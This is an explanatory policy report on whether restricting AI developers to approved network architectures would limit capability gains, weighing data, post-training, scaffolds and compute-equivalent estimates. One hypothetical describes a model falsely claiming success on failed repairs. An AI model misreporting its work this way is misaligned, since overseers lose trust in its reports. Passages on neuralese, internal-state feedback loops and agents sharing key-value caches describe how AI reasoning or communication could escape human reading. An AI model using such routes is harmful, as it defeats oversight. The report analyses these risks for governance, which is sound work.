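# Capability gains from training data, environments and scaffolding when AI architectures are fixed

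## What an architecture-only restriction fixes and what it leaves free

An architecture-only restriction limits AI developers, or the AI systems that do research for them, to an approved list of neural-network designs. It leaves everything else unrestricted, including the training data, the training tasks, the computation a finished model may use and the software around it. The idea appeals because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and because some designs would let a model reason at length without writing any of it down for people to read. Such restrictions have been proposed but are not in force. Their effect would depend on how much of a model's ability and behaviour comes from the network's design rather than from the steps that follow.

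### How developers build and use a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its architecture is the design of the network that computes these probabilities, including which operations it performs, in what order and with what connections. Most current models use some version of the transformer, a stack of layers that each mix information between positions in the text (attention) and then process every position separately. The weights are the numbers used in these operations. In a toy network with the formula max(0, ax + b), the formula is the architecture, and a and b are the weights. If b = 0, changing a from 1 to −1 makes the network respond only to negative inputs instead of only to positive ones, while the formula stays the same. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of weights or more,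 far too many to set by hand.

Training sets the weights. In pretraining, developers start from random weights, run a huge body of text through the network and keep adjusting the weights to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model. Developers judge it by its pretraining loss, the average of −ln p over text held back from training, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as e raised to the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 4.

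All later training is post-training. Some of it is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Most of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader turns each attempt into a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward attempts more likely. The tasks, the tools for attempting them and the grader together form a reinforcement-learning environment. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the same stage teaches models both to solve science problems and write code and to be helpful, honest and harmless.

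Running a trained model is called inference. The weights don't change during inference, but a developer can still use more computation on each question, for example by having the model write out a chain of thought before it answers or by generating many answers and keeping the best. A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that turns the model into an agent.

A model's response to a request can improve without any change to its architecture. Suppose a user asks it to fix a short program that averages a list of numbers and crashes when the list is empty. With random weights, the model outputs gibberish. After pretraining on text that includes code, it can connect the crash with division by zero, but it only continues text, so it may follow the request with another exercise, as a web page of exercises would. After fine-tuning, it replies with a repaired program. Reinforcement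 learning on thousands of programming tasks with automatic tests makes the repair correct more often. A longer chain of thought lets the model work out that returning zero for an empty list would hide the error, and a scaffold lets it run the program, read the error message and try again.

The later stages can add a great deal of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that models with similar pretraining losses can end up with very different capabilities, but it doesn't control for architecture, so it can't establish how much a fixed architecture could gain.

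Capability, what a model is able to do, is also separate from disposition, what it tends to do across situations. Suppose the model in the example repairs 60 out of 100 broken programs and falsely claims success on half of its failures. More training on programming problems might raise the 60 to 80 without changing the rate of false claims among failures, so only capability would change. Fine-tuning on examples in which an assistant admits its failures might instead end the false claims and leave the 60 where it was, changing only disposition. All three models would have the same architecture, so an inspector who looked only at that could not tell them apart.

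### What the rule covers

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is its scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. This notation leaves the architecture implicit. If we write the architecture as f, the agent becomes (f, θ, Σ). An architecture-only restriction limits f to an approved set and lets developers change θ and Σ freely. An automated researcher under such a rule could retrain a model every week and rewrite its scaffold every hour.

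An architecture-only restriction still allows most known kinds of self-improvement. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort these by whether the system can change its parameters (the weights), training data, objective, architecture or overall code. Ordinary training changes only the parameters. A model that learns from its own answers or sets itself new problems also changes its data, and one that grades itself also changes its objective. All of these leave the architecture fixed. The only two technical categories that change it are systems that rewrite their own structure or learning algorithm, and full recursive self-improvement, which Weston and Foerster describe as still theoretical.

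The restriction would stop work like that of ASI-ARCH, an automated system for inventing network designs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes how the system proposes a new design, writes the code for it inside a large existing codebase, checks it and then trains a model from scratch, because there is no other way to find out whether the design is any good. A later system of the same type, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), does three separate jobs: designing architectures, preparing training data and designing training algorithms. The restriction would stop the architecture work and allow the other two.

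### Neighbouring rules

The nearest detailed proposal would restrict much more than architectures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its "AI Technique Whitelist" would cover architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust weights), methods of curating and generating data, and training algorithms. Training runs above 10²² floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute, could use only techniques on the list, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run in writing. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach that threshold, and smaller runs would need no approval. The list leaves out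 methods that do not change the weights, such as prompting, so scaffolds would remain mostly free. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

A compute cap limits the arithmetic used in training, whatever the model's design. The same draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and post-training runs above 10²³ on existing models. Such a cap works only under two conditions, given in *The Closing Window* (2026): advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models that developers can train below the threshold must stay harmless. Better data and algorithms make the second condition harder to meet. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user read this as bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute.

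A capability limit applies to what the finished system can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but settled for a compute limit because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, alongside other measurements, to gauge capability. But perplexity describes the base model and, as Kaplan points out, does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as near equals. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis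 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would do some good but less than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game it. They note that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text.

Proposals that single out architecture are milder than an approved list, and neither of the following two would forbid any particular network. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, let outsiders verify the disclosures, and publish a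 policy on such designs.

### Where architecture ends

A rule that depends on the word "architecture" needs a definition, and two reasonable ones give different answers. A narrow definition covers the types of operation in the network and how they connect, treating sizes as settings, while a broad one includes sizes too. *Out of Control* (2025), a paper on applying control theory to AI alignment, lists parameter count, depth, width, sparsity and recurrence among a model's architectural properties. To help against hidden reasoning, a broad definition should also cover every way the network's internal numbers can be fed back into it, regardless of which program does so. The table applies both definitions to some awkward cases.

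| Change | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| More experts in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks | Does not count | Counts |
| Longer context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once | Does not count, unless the attention pattern changes | Counts |
| Small trainable adapter, a set of extra weights beside the frozen original ones | Does not count if it merges into the original weights | Counts until it merges |
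| New optimizer or loss function (the score that training tries to lower) | Does not count | Does not count |
| External memory that stores text | Does not count | Does not count |
| Scaffold that feeds internal states back into the model | Does not count | Counts |

Increasing the number of experts from 64 to 128 while the router still picks eight roughly doubles the weights in those layers but barely changes the computation per token. A narrow definition of architecture would therefore treat a much larger model as the same architecture. Developers can often lengthen the context window just by rescaling the signal that marks each token's position and then training on longer documents. If they reduce the computation a longer window requires by having each token attend to only some of the earlier ones, they change the pattern of connections, which counts as an architectural change even under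 the narrow definition.

Adapters are harder to police. The common low-rank kind freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter holds 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The adapter adds a branch to the network during training. Afterwards, the developer can remove the branch by replacing W with W + BA, which has the same shape. Someone who examined the finished model would find the approved architecture with different weights. Adapters that insert a new non-linear layer can't be merged this way, and they count as architectural changes under either definition.

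An architecture-only restriction clearly leaves the optimizer and the loss function free, because they act on the network during training and are not part of it afterwards. *Out of Control* puts training in a separate layer from architecture, and Weston and Foerster also separate the objective from the architecture. An exception is a new loss that needs an extra output layer, since adding the layer changes the architecture. A government that wanted to control optimizers and loss functions would need the wider list of Scher and colleagues.

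External memory is usually a store of notes or documents from which the scaffold copies passages into the prompt, where the network reads them like any other text. A rule could define "architecture" to cover the entire system, including memory, but then every change of scaffold would need approval and the rule would no longer be architecture-only. Memory that holds the network's internal numbers is a different case. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose whether agents share "memories" in that form.

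Feeding a model's internal states back into it is the case that matters most for oversight. As the forum post *What is neuralese?* explains, a model using a chain of thought writes text that people can read, and that text goes back in for another pass. In the alternative, a long stream of numbers goes back in instead. According to the Frontier Model Forum, standard transformers and mixture-of-experts models cannot carry out long reasoning without the written version. A designer can remove that limit by building a loop into the network, which would count as a change to the architecture under both definitions. *What is neuralese?* relays a press leak that OpenAI's Astra model, then unreleased, reuses some of its layers in such a loop, though it still needs a written chain of thought to reason well. But an outside program can also take the numbers from the last layer and pass them back as the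 next input. This would not count as a change to the architecture under the narrow definition, because every operation inside the network stays the same. Further training, which the restriction leaves free, could teach the model to exploit the loop.

One solution is to regulate a property of the computation instead of a list of parts. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure, first defined by researchers at Google DeepMind, that is a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. Applied to the model and scaffold together, it should register a feedback loop anywhere in the system. Redwood Research acknowledges that the measure also has a gap. Agents can pass each other parts of their key-value caches, the intermediate results a transformer stores to avoid recomputing them for earlier text. This might let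 them communicate in ways that people cannot read, while barely raising the measured depth. Ren and colleagues class these caches as transient state, not as part of the agent's configuration, so a rule written in their terms would miss the exchange too.

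## How much progress comes from data and how much from model design

An architecture-only restriction would slow AI development much more if most gains came from better network designs than if they came from better data. Several researchers have tried to divide past gains between the two, mostly for pretraining. Their answers depend heavily on the years they cover and the size of their test models.

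### Compute-equivalent gain

A cleaner set of training documents might raise a model's score on a science exam by four points, while a new optimizer might lower its pretraining loss by 0.02. To compare the two, researchers convert each into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied this measure to techniques that developers add after pretraining. Suppose a model trained with compute C has performance p, and an added technique raises this to p\*. If a model of the same family would need compute C′ to reach p\* without the technique, then

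compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

For example, if a technique raises the score of a model trained with 10²² operations from 40% to 50%, and models of the same family need 5 × 10²² operations to reach 50% without it, the gain is equivalent to 5 times the training compute.

C′ is hard to find exactly because doing so requires a series of models of different sizes, all trained the same way. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often could only give a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. The table gives some of Davidson and colleagues' other estimates.

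| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
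| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques, nearly all of which leave the architecture unchanged, had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But the InstructGPT row shows that a single gain figure means little outside the benchmark used to measure it. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, while more pretraining compute tends to help with almost every task.

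Since 2023, developers have moved from short fine-tuning runs to large-scale reinforcement learning. In a review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Ho estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10 on difficult science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. The figure of under 1% therefore describes the fine-tuning of 2023, and the companies have published too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to update it.

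### Old recipes on new data

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of data with model design. It uses one openly published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture as well as the optimizer, the method of choosing starting weights, the learning-rate schedule (how large the adjustments to the weights are at each point in training) and other settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 there were collections like UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to choose documents likely to improve a model.

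Patel and Han then trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They compared the results using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use pretraining loss because each model would do best on text like its own training data. OLMES scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random seeds.

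At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data brought a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes brought 3.7. Fixed effects for data and recipe, added together, explained 88% of the variance in scores, so new data helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one.

If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, effects that add in the score multiply when expressed as compute. The total efficiency gain would then be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. A developer who kept the 2019 recipe and improved only the data would have become 12 times more efficient instead of 44, but would still have gained ln 12.0 ÷ ln 44.4 = 2.48 ÷ 3.79, or about 66%, of the improvement in scores.

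Freezing only the architecture is less restrictive than freezing the whole recipe, because developers can still change optimizers, schedules and starting weights. Patel and Han did not measure the effect of these changes separately. If these changes accounted for half of the recipe gain on the log scale, a factor of √3.7 or about 1.9, a developer with a frozen architecture would have kept a 23-fold gain, or 83% of the total on that scale. The 66% figure is therefore better read as a minimum for this experiment.

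### Why the size of the experiment matters

Data may well matter less in a training run of 10²⁶ operations than in one of 10¹⁹, which is ten million times smaller. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and does badly if junk takes up much of it, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. Frontier developers need especially large amounts of text because they train on up to 100 times more than would be optimal for training compute alone, so that the model is cheap to run.

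Architecture may also matter more at scale. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making large amounts of compute usable. As networks and clusters grow, the signals that adjust the weights can explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes impractically slow. Mixture-of-experts layers, more efficient forms of attention and better-placed normalization (steps that keep the network's internal numbers in a workable range) push these limits back. Small training runs never reach the limits, so they show almost none of the benefit of the newer designs in removing them. If an old design can't train stably at 10²⁵ operations, there may be no C′ at which it catches up, which would make the compute-equivalent gain meaningless.

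This is a good argument that architecture mattered in the past, but a weaker one against a rule adopted now. A list of approved designs would presumably include the ones that already train stably at today's scale, so the rule could only block solutions to the next set of limits. Some of those solutions would not be architectural and would still be allowed. FlashAttention, for example, reorganizes the attention calculation to use memory better without changing what the network computes.

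The experiment also leaves out most of what developers now do to improve data. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a collection, and because they pretrained on public text, their results do not measure gains from paid experts' examples or from reinforcement-learning environments. Data's true share of progress could therefore be larger than 66%, even if filtering web pages matters less for big models.

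### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 to two changes. A new architecture was by far the larger of the two.

They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. Training with the new method on C/f(C) operations gives the same result as training with the old one on C operations. For some changes, f is roughly the same at every scale. An improvement is scale-dependent if f grows with C.

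Most of the changes they tested gave gains of less than a factor of 2, and these gains did not depend on scale. They swapped out components of a small transformer one at a time, including the activation function, the normalization, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. The individual gains also overstated the total. Multiplied together, and with the move to the transformer included, they came to a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

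The transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grows with compute. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and measured how far each model's loss was above 1.9, their estimate of the lowest achievable loss. This excess fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the number of training operations. To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to about C^1.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its compute advantage about 2.4 times larger. A transformer without most of its post-2017 improvements had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements did little to change how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

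The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for allocating compute. Until 2022, the standard advice was to use most of any extra compute for a larger network. The "Chinchilla" result, named after a DeepMind model, showed that developers should increase network size and training text in equal proportion. Following this rule changes none of the network's operations, so the architecture still counts as fixed under a narrow definition, though it may not under one that includes parameter counts.

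Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain on a log scale.

The conflict with Patel and Han arises mostly because their comparison starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and so leaves out the largest architectural change of the period. Without the switch to the transformer, Gundlach and colleagues' figures give an efficiency gain of about 9.6 times, more than half of which (on a log scale) came from the Chinchilla rule. The remaining factor of 2.6 covers mixture-of-experts designs, optimizers and schedules. Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 for recipes is of the same order. Both studies suggest that changes to the transformer's design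 have brought modest efficiency gains since its invention.

The effect of an architecture freeze would therefore depend on when it began. On these figures, allowing only LSTMs would have reduced developers' compute efficiency by a factor of several hundred by 2023. Allowing only the original transformer would have reduced it by a factor of at most 2.6, not counting the difficulty of making larger runs work. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would also have kept growing as developers bought more compute, even if they invented nothing new.

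The important unknown for a rule adopted today is whether another architectural change as large as the transformer remains to be found. Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures, and warn that these could look unimpressive, or even worse than existing ones, until someone trains them at scale. An architecture-only restriction would block this kind of discovery, and we can't use the record of small improvements since 2017 to estimate how much that would be worth.

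These estimates should be treated cautiously, though, because the models had between 1.6 and 29 million weights and the extrapolation to 2023 covers several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves stay fixed at the small scale where they were measured. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in all of these variations.

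They also didn't run any experiments on data. Based on earlier work, they estimate that better data contributed a factor of at most about 3, because most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. That is well below Patel and Han's 12.0 and would fit the idea that filtering matters less at scale. But the same comparison included a newer dataset with a claimed tenfold gain, and UltraFineWeb is newer than that dataset.

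### The wider case for data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really data progress. The Epoch AI review considers Millidge's argument the best one for this view. Millidge observes that developers have replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well on. The review adds that Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, was taking in more than a billion dollars a year. It also cites DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

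That looks like a gain of more than 30, but it leaves out the resources used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the resources needed to reproduce existing abilities, but by itself it does not give a frontier developer abilities that no earlier model had. A second problem with gains from targeted data is that the targets often resemble the benchmarks. A model can improve faster on the tests than at real work, and any estimate based on benchmark scores will then overstate how much data contributed. Ho suspects this inflates the figures somewhat, but not enormously, because models transfer some of what they learn to other tasks.

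Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), separates data from several kinds of technical work that are usually grouped under one label. He estimates that the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, including optimizers and architectures, is probably less than tenfold, excluding the transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it.

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a drop of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and more efficient use of the hardware 2.5. The three factors other than cheaper hardware multiply to 100. A developer who had frozen the whole learning algorithm would still have gained a factor of 8 × 2.5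 = 20, or 65% of the 100-fold gain on a log scale. This is close to the 66% from Patel and Han, but it adds little independent support because it is a rough guess and Byrnes disclaims any expertise in training language models.

Byrnes also describes architectural progress that none of these figures include. Attention in the original transformer used so much memory on long texts that training became impractical. Later variants store less for each token, which allows much longer context windows. These variants change the network's operations, so they are new architectures under any reasonable definition. Byrnes considers them very important but can't quantify their effect. They would barely improve scores on short multiple-choice questions, but would help far more with an agent that has to keep a large codebase in context.

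### What is known about frontier models

Small experiments are useful only if they resemble what happens inside the leading companies, where the evidence is much less detailed. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. This guess includes progress from post-training and data, but the estimates behind it are mostly for pretraining, and their error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

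Ho finds it hard to believe that new designs could explain a rate like tenfold a year. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a million-fold improvement between two fairly similar transformers. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements both contributed. Data better explains why capabilities kept rising over a year in which training compute grew little, because scale-dependent improvements produce gains only as compute increases.

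Anthropic's recent disclosures also point to large gains without large increases in compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained on less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. In a forum thread, backslashN noted that the figure includes post-training. A reply pointed out that the strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

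"Algorithmic progress" in this sense could mean a better architecture, better data or better reinforcement learning. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Better prediction of text can't explain that rise, so the likely source is post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the same index. Like the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, these comparisons don't control for architecture, and the evaluation settings also differed.

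Scale dependence could still inflate the yearly efficiency gains that companies measure for themselves. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its best model on 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and on 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. Part of that gain may come from the extra compute, which makes scale-dependent methods look better. To remove this effect, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

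The correction is small because compute grows only a few-fold between comparisons. If companies measure progress this way, as Davidson guesses, the transformer's old advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect their figures, since both sides of the comparison use transformers. A large yearly gain would then have to come mainly from recent work on data, training methods or unpublished designs.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). On held-out text from the company's own codebase, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Larger runs, more code in the training data or a new architecture could each have caused the acceleration, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell which did. Estimates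 of the shares of progress due to data and model design that rely on public recipes from 2019 to 2025 may therefore already be out of date. A company could measure the current split by adding to Davidson's comparison one run that trains the old architecture with the new data and training methods.

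## Raising capability through training data

Pretraining adjusts a network's weights to better predict the text its developer supplies, so the choice of text determines much of what the network learns. It learns to predict menus from a page of garbled menus, but training on a worked algebra solution teaches it to predict each step from the previous ones, which helps it solve algebra problems later.

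### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson, in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three things a developer's training data can lack: quantity, quality and coverage. Increasing quantity means adding more data of a kind the developer already has, such as extra encyclopedia articles. Improving quality means showing the same skills at a higher level, for example with an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem instead of a student's muddled one. Broadening coverage means adding skills that are missing from the data altogether. For example, a developer may have plenty of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building one cell by cell, so the model has little to learn the process from.

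The subjects a model's training data covers can determine what it is able to do, even when its architecture stays the same. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers used a classifier to identify medical tokens and excluded them from the training loss. Models with up to 521 million weights became much worse at predicting medical text but stayed fairly good at predicting other text, although the strictest filtering also reduced their general ability somewhat.

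### From web pages to a training set

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current data pipeline in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters. Its web data started as 245 billion raw pages.

The first step is extraction, which turns a web page's HTML into plain text. Common tools often corrupt or drop formulas and program code, so Reflection wrote its own. A model learns very little from a sentence that explains a formula if the formula is missing.

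The next step is deduplication. Removing exact copies left 97 billion documents, and removing near-copies then cut the remaining tokens by about half. This helps without adding information, because the developer no longer uses compute to memorise the same press release hundreds of times and has more left for text the model can still learn from. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated passages inside a collection reduce the benefit of training compute, though its largest model had only 344 million weights.

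Reflection filtered the pages in two rounds, starting with simple rules such as limits on document length. It then had a strong language model judge whether several hundred thousand pages were worth keeping, and trained a small classifier to reproduce those judgments on the rest with little compute. The table leaves out non-English pages.

| Stage | Tokens left (trillions) | Share removed at this stage |
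|---|---|---|
| After removing exact copies | 111.0 | |
| After removing near-copies | 52.7 | 53% |
| After simple rules | 19.5 | 63% |
| After the classifier | 9.7 | 50% |

To test its classifier, Reflection trained models of increasing size on the same English web pages and changed only the classifier that ranked the pages. Reflection's classifier gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.35 over a widely used open classifier, measured by loss on held-out web text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) suggests that filtering raises benchmark scores mainly by removing bad text, and much less by making the training set resemble the good examples that the classifier learned from. With the bad text removed, a larger share of the model's updates comes from text it can learn from.

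Filters can also throw away the best material. Standard web-filtering rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in Reflection's final sets of mathematical, scientific and programming pages, presumably because formulas and code don't look like ordinary prose. Reflection avoided this by sorting pages by subject and then filtering each subject separately.

The last step is to choose the mixture. Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens were 35% English web pages, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics, and 5% web pages in other languages. The mixture determines how much the model trains on each skill, so raising code from 10% to 35% of a fixed token budget would train it on 3.5 times as much code. Reflection also repeated the best English pages about twice and weaker ones less often, which raised compute efficiency by roughly 10% over sampling them evenly.

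### Rewriting text with a model

A developer who has run out of good pages can have a model rewrite existing ones as questions and answers, tutorials or mathematics problems. The facts still come mostly from the source page, but the new form is more useful for training because it puts a question directly before its answer and includes the intermediate steps. Training on several wordings of a fact also helps the model learn the fact rather than just one sentence. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use language models through chat.

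The idea grew out of experiments from 2023 such as TinyStories and Microsoft's Phi, in which small models learned from stories or textbooks that larger models had written from scratch. These experiments did not show whether synthetic text would help in pretraining at larger scale, or whether the small models were simply copying the large ones. Evidence on both questions comes from DatologyAI's experiments, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025).

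| Study | Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Baseline | Result with rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | DCLM, a filtered web collection: average score 13.77 on 12 benchmarks | 15.31, with half the tokens from pages rewritten as mathematics problems |
| Kang and colleagues | 0.1 to 3 billion | Up to 200 billion | Unfiltered web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets, with one-third rewritten text |
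| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 180 billion | RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web collection: 56.6% on 14 benchmarks | 63.7% |

The size of the gain depends a lot on how clean the baseline was. Kang and colleagues compared against unfiltered text, so ordinary filtering might have produced part of their speed-up. DatologyAI, which has a product to sell, rewrote pages from a better collection than its baseline, so some of its 7 points came from choosing better sources. A smaller test in the same paper better isolates the effect of rewriting. Models with a billion weights scored 45.6% when trained on half good and half poor web pages, and 48.6% when the poor half was replaced with text rewritten from poor pages.

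Bigger rewriting models mostly don't produce better training data. Niklaus and colleagues got scores of 13.80 with a rewriter of 270 million weights, 15.31 with one of a billion and 14.76 with one of 27 billion. Even when the model in training had 6.2 billion weights, the billion-weight rewriter did almost as well as any larger one. This is good evidence that much of the benefit comes from the form of the text, because bigger rewriters should produce better data if rewriting worked mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge.

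Rewritten text seems to work best as a supplement. Kang and colleagues found that training on it alone was no faster than training on web text, and that training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse. They also found synthetic data less favourable as models grew. DatologyAI's advantage over RedPajama held steady at about 7 points for models with 1 to 8 billion weights, but these are all small by current standards.

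### Generating problems and learning from other models

Unlike rewriting, which keeps the content of a page, problem generation adds new tasks. Beam's developers did this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, whose first phase used 850 billion tokens. For example, they turned a derivation from a research paper into a self-contained problem and withheld the result. Models then produced solutions, which the pipeline checked against the published answer or by running code. It repaired, regenerated or discarded failures. The resulting training data includes intermediate steps that research papers tend to skip, with some assurance that they lead to the right answer. Reflection also measured how often its current model solved each problem and favoured problems near the limit of the model's ability.

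Checking can make generated data better than a typical answer from the model that generated it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt. One attempt per problem gives about 20 correct solutions. Ten independent attempts per problem, with a perfect checker, give at least one correct solution to about 89 of the problems (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Training on those solutions can teach the model to solve in one attempt problems that used to take it several.

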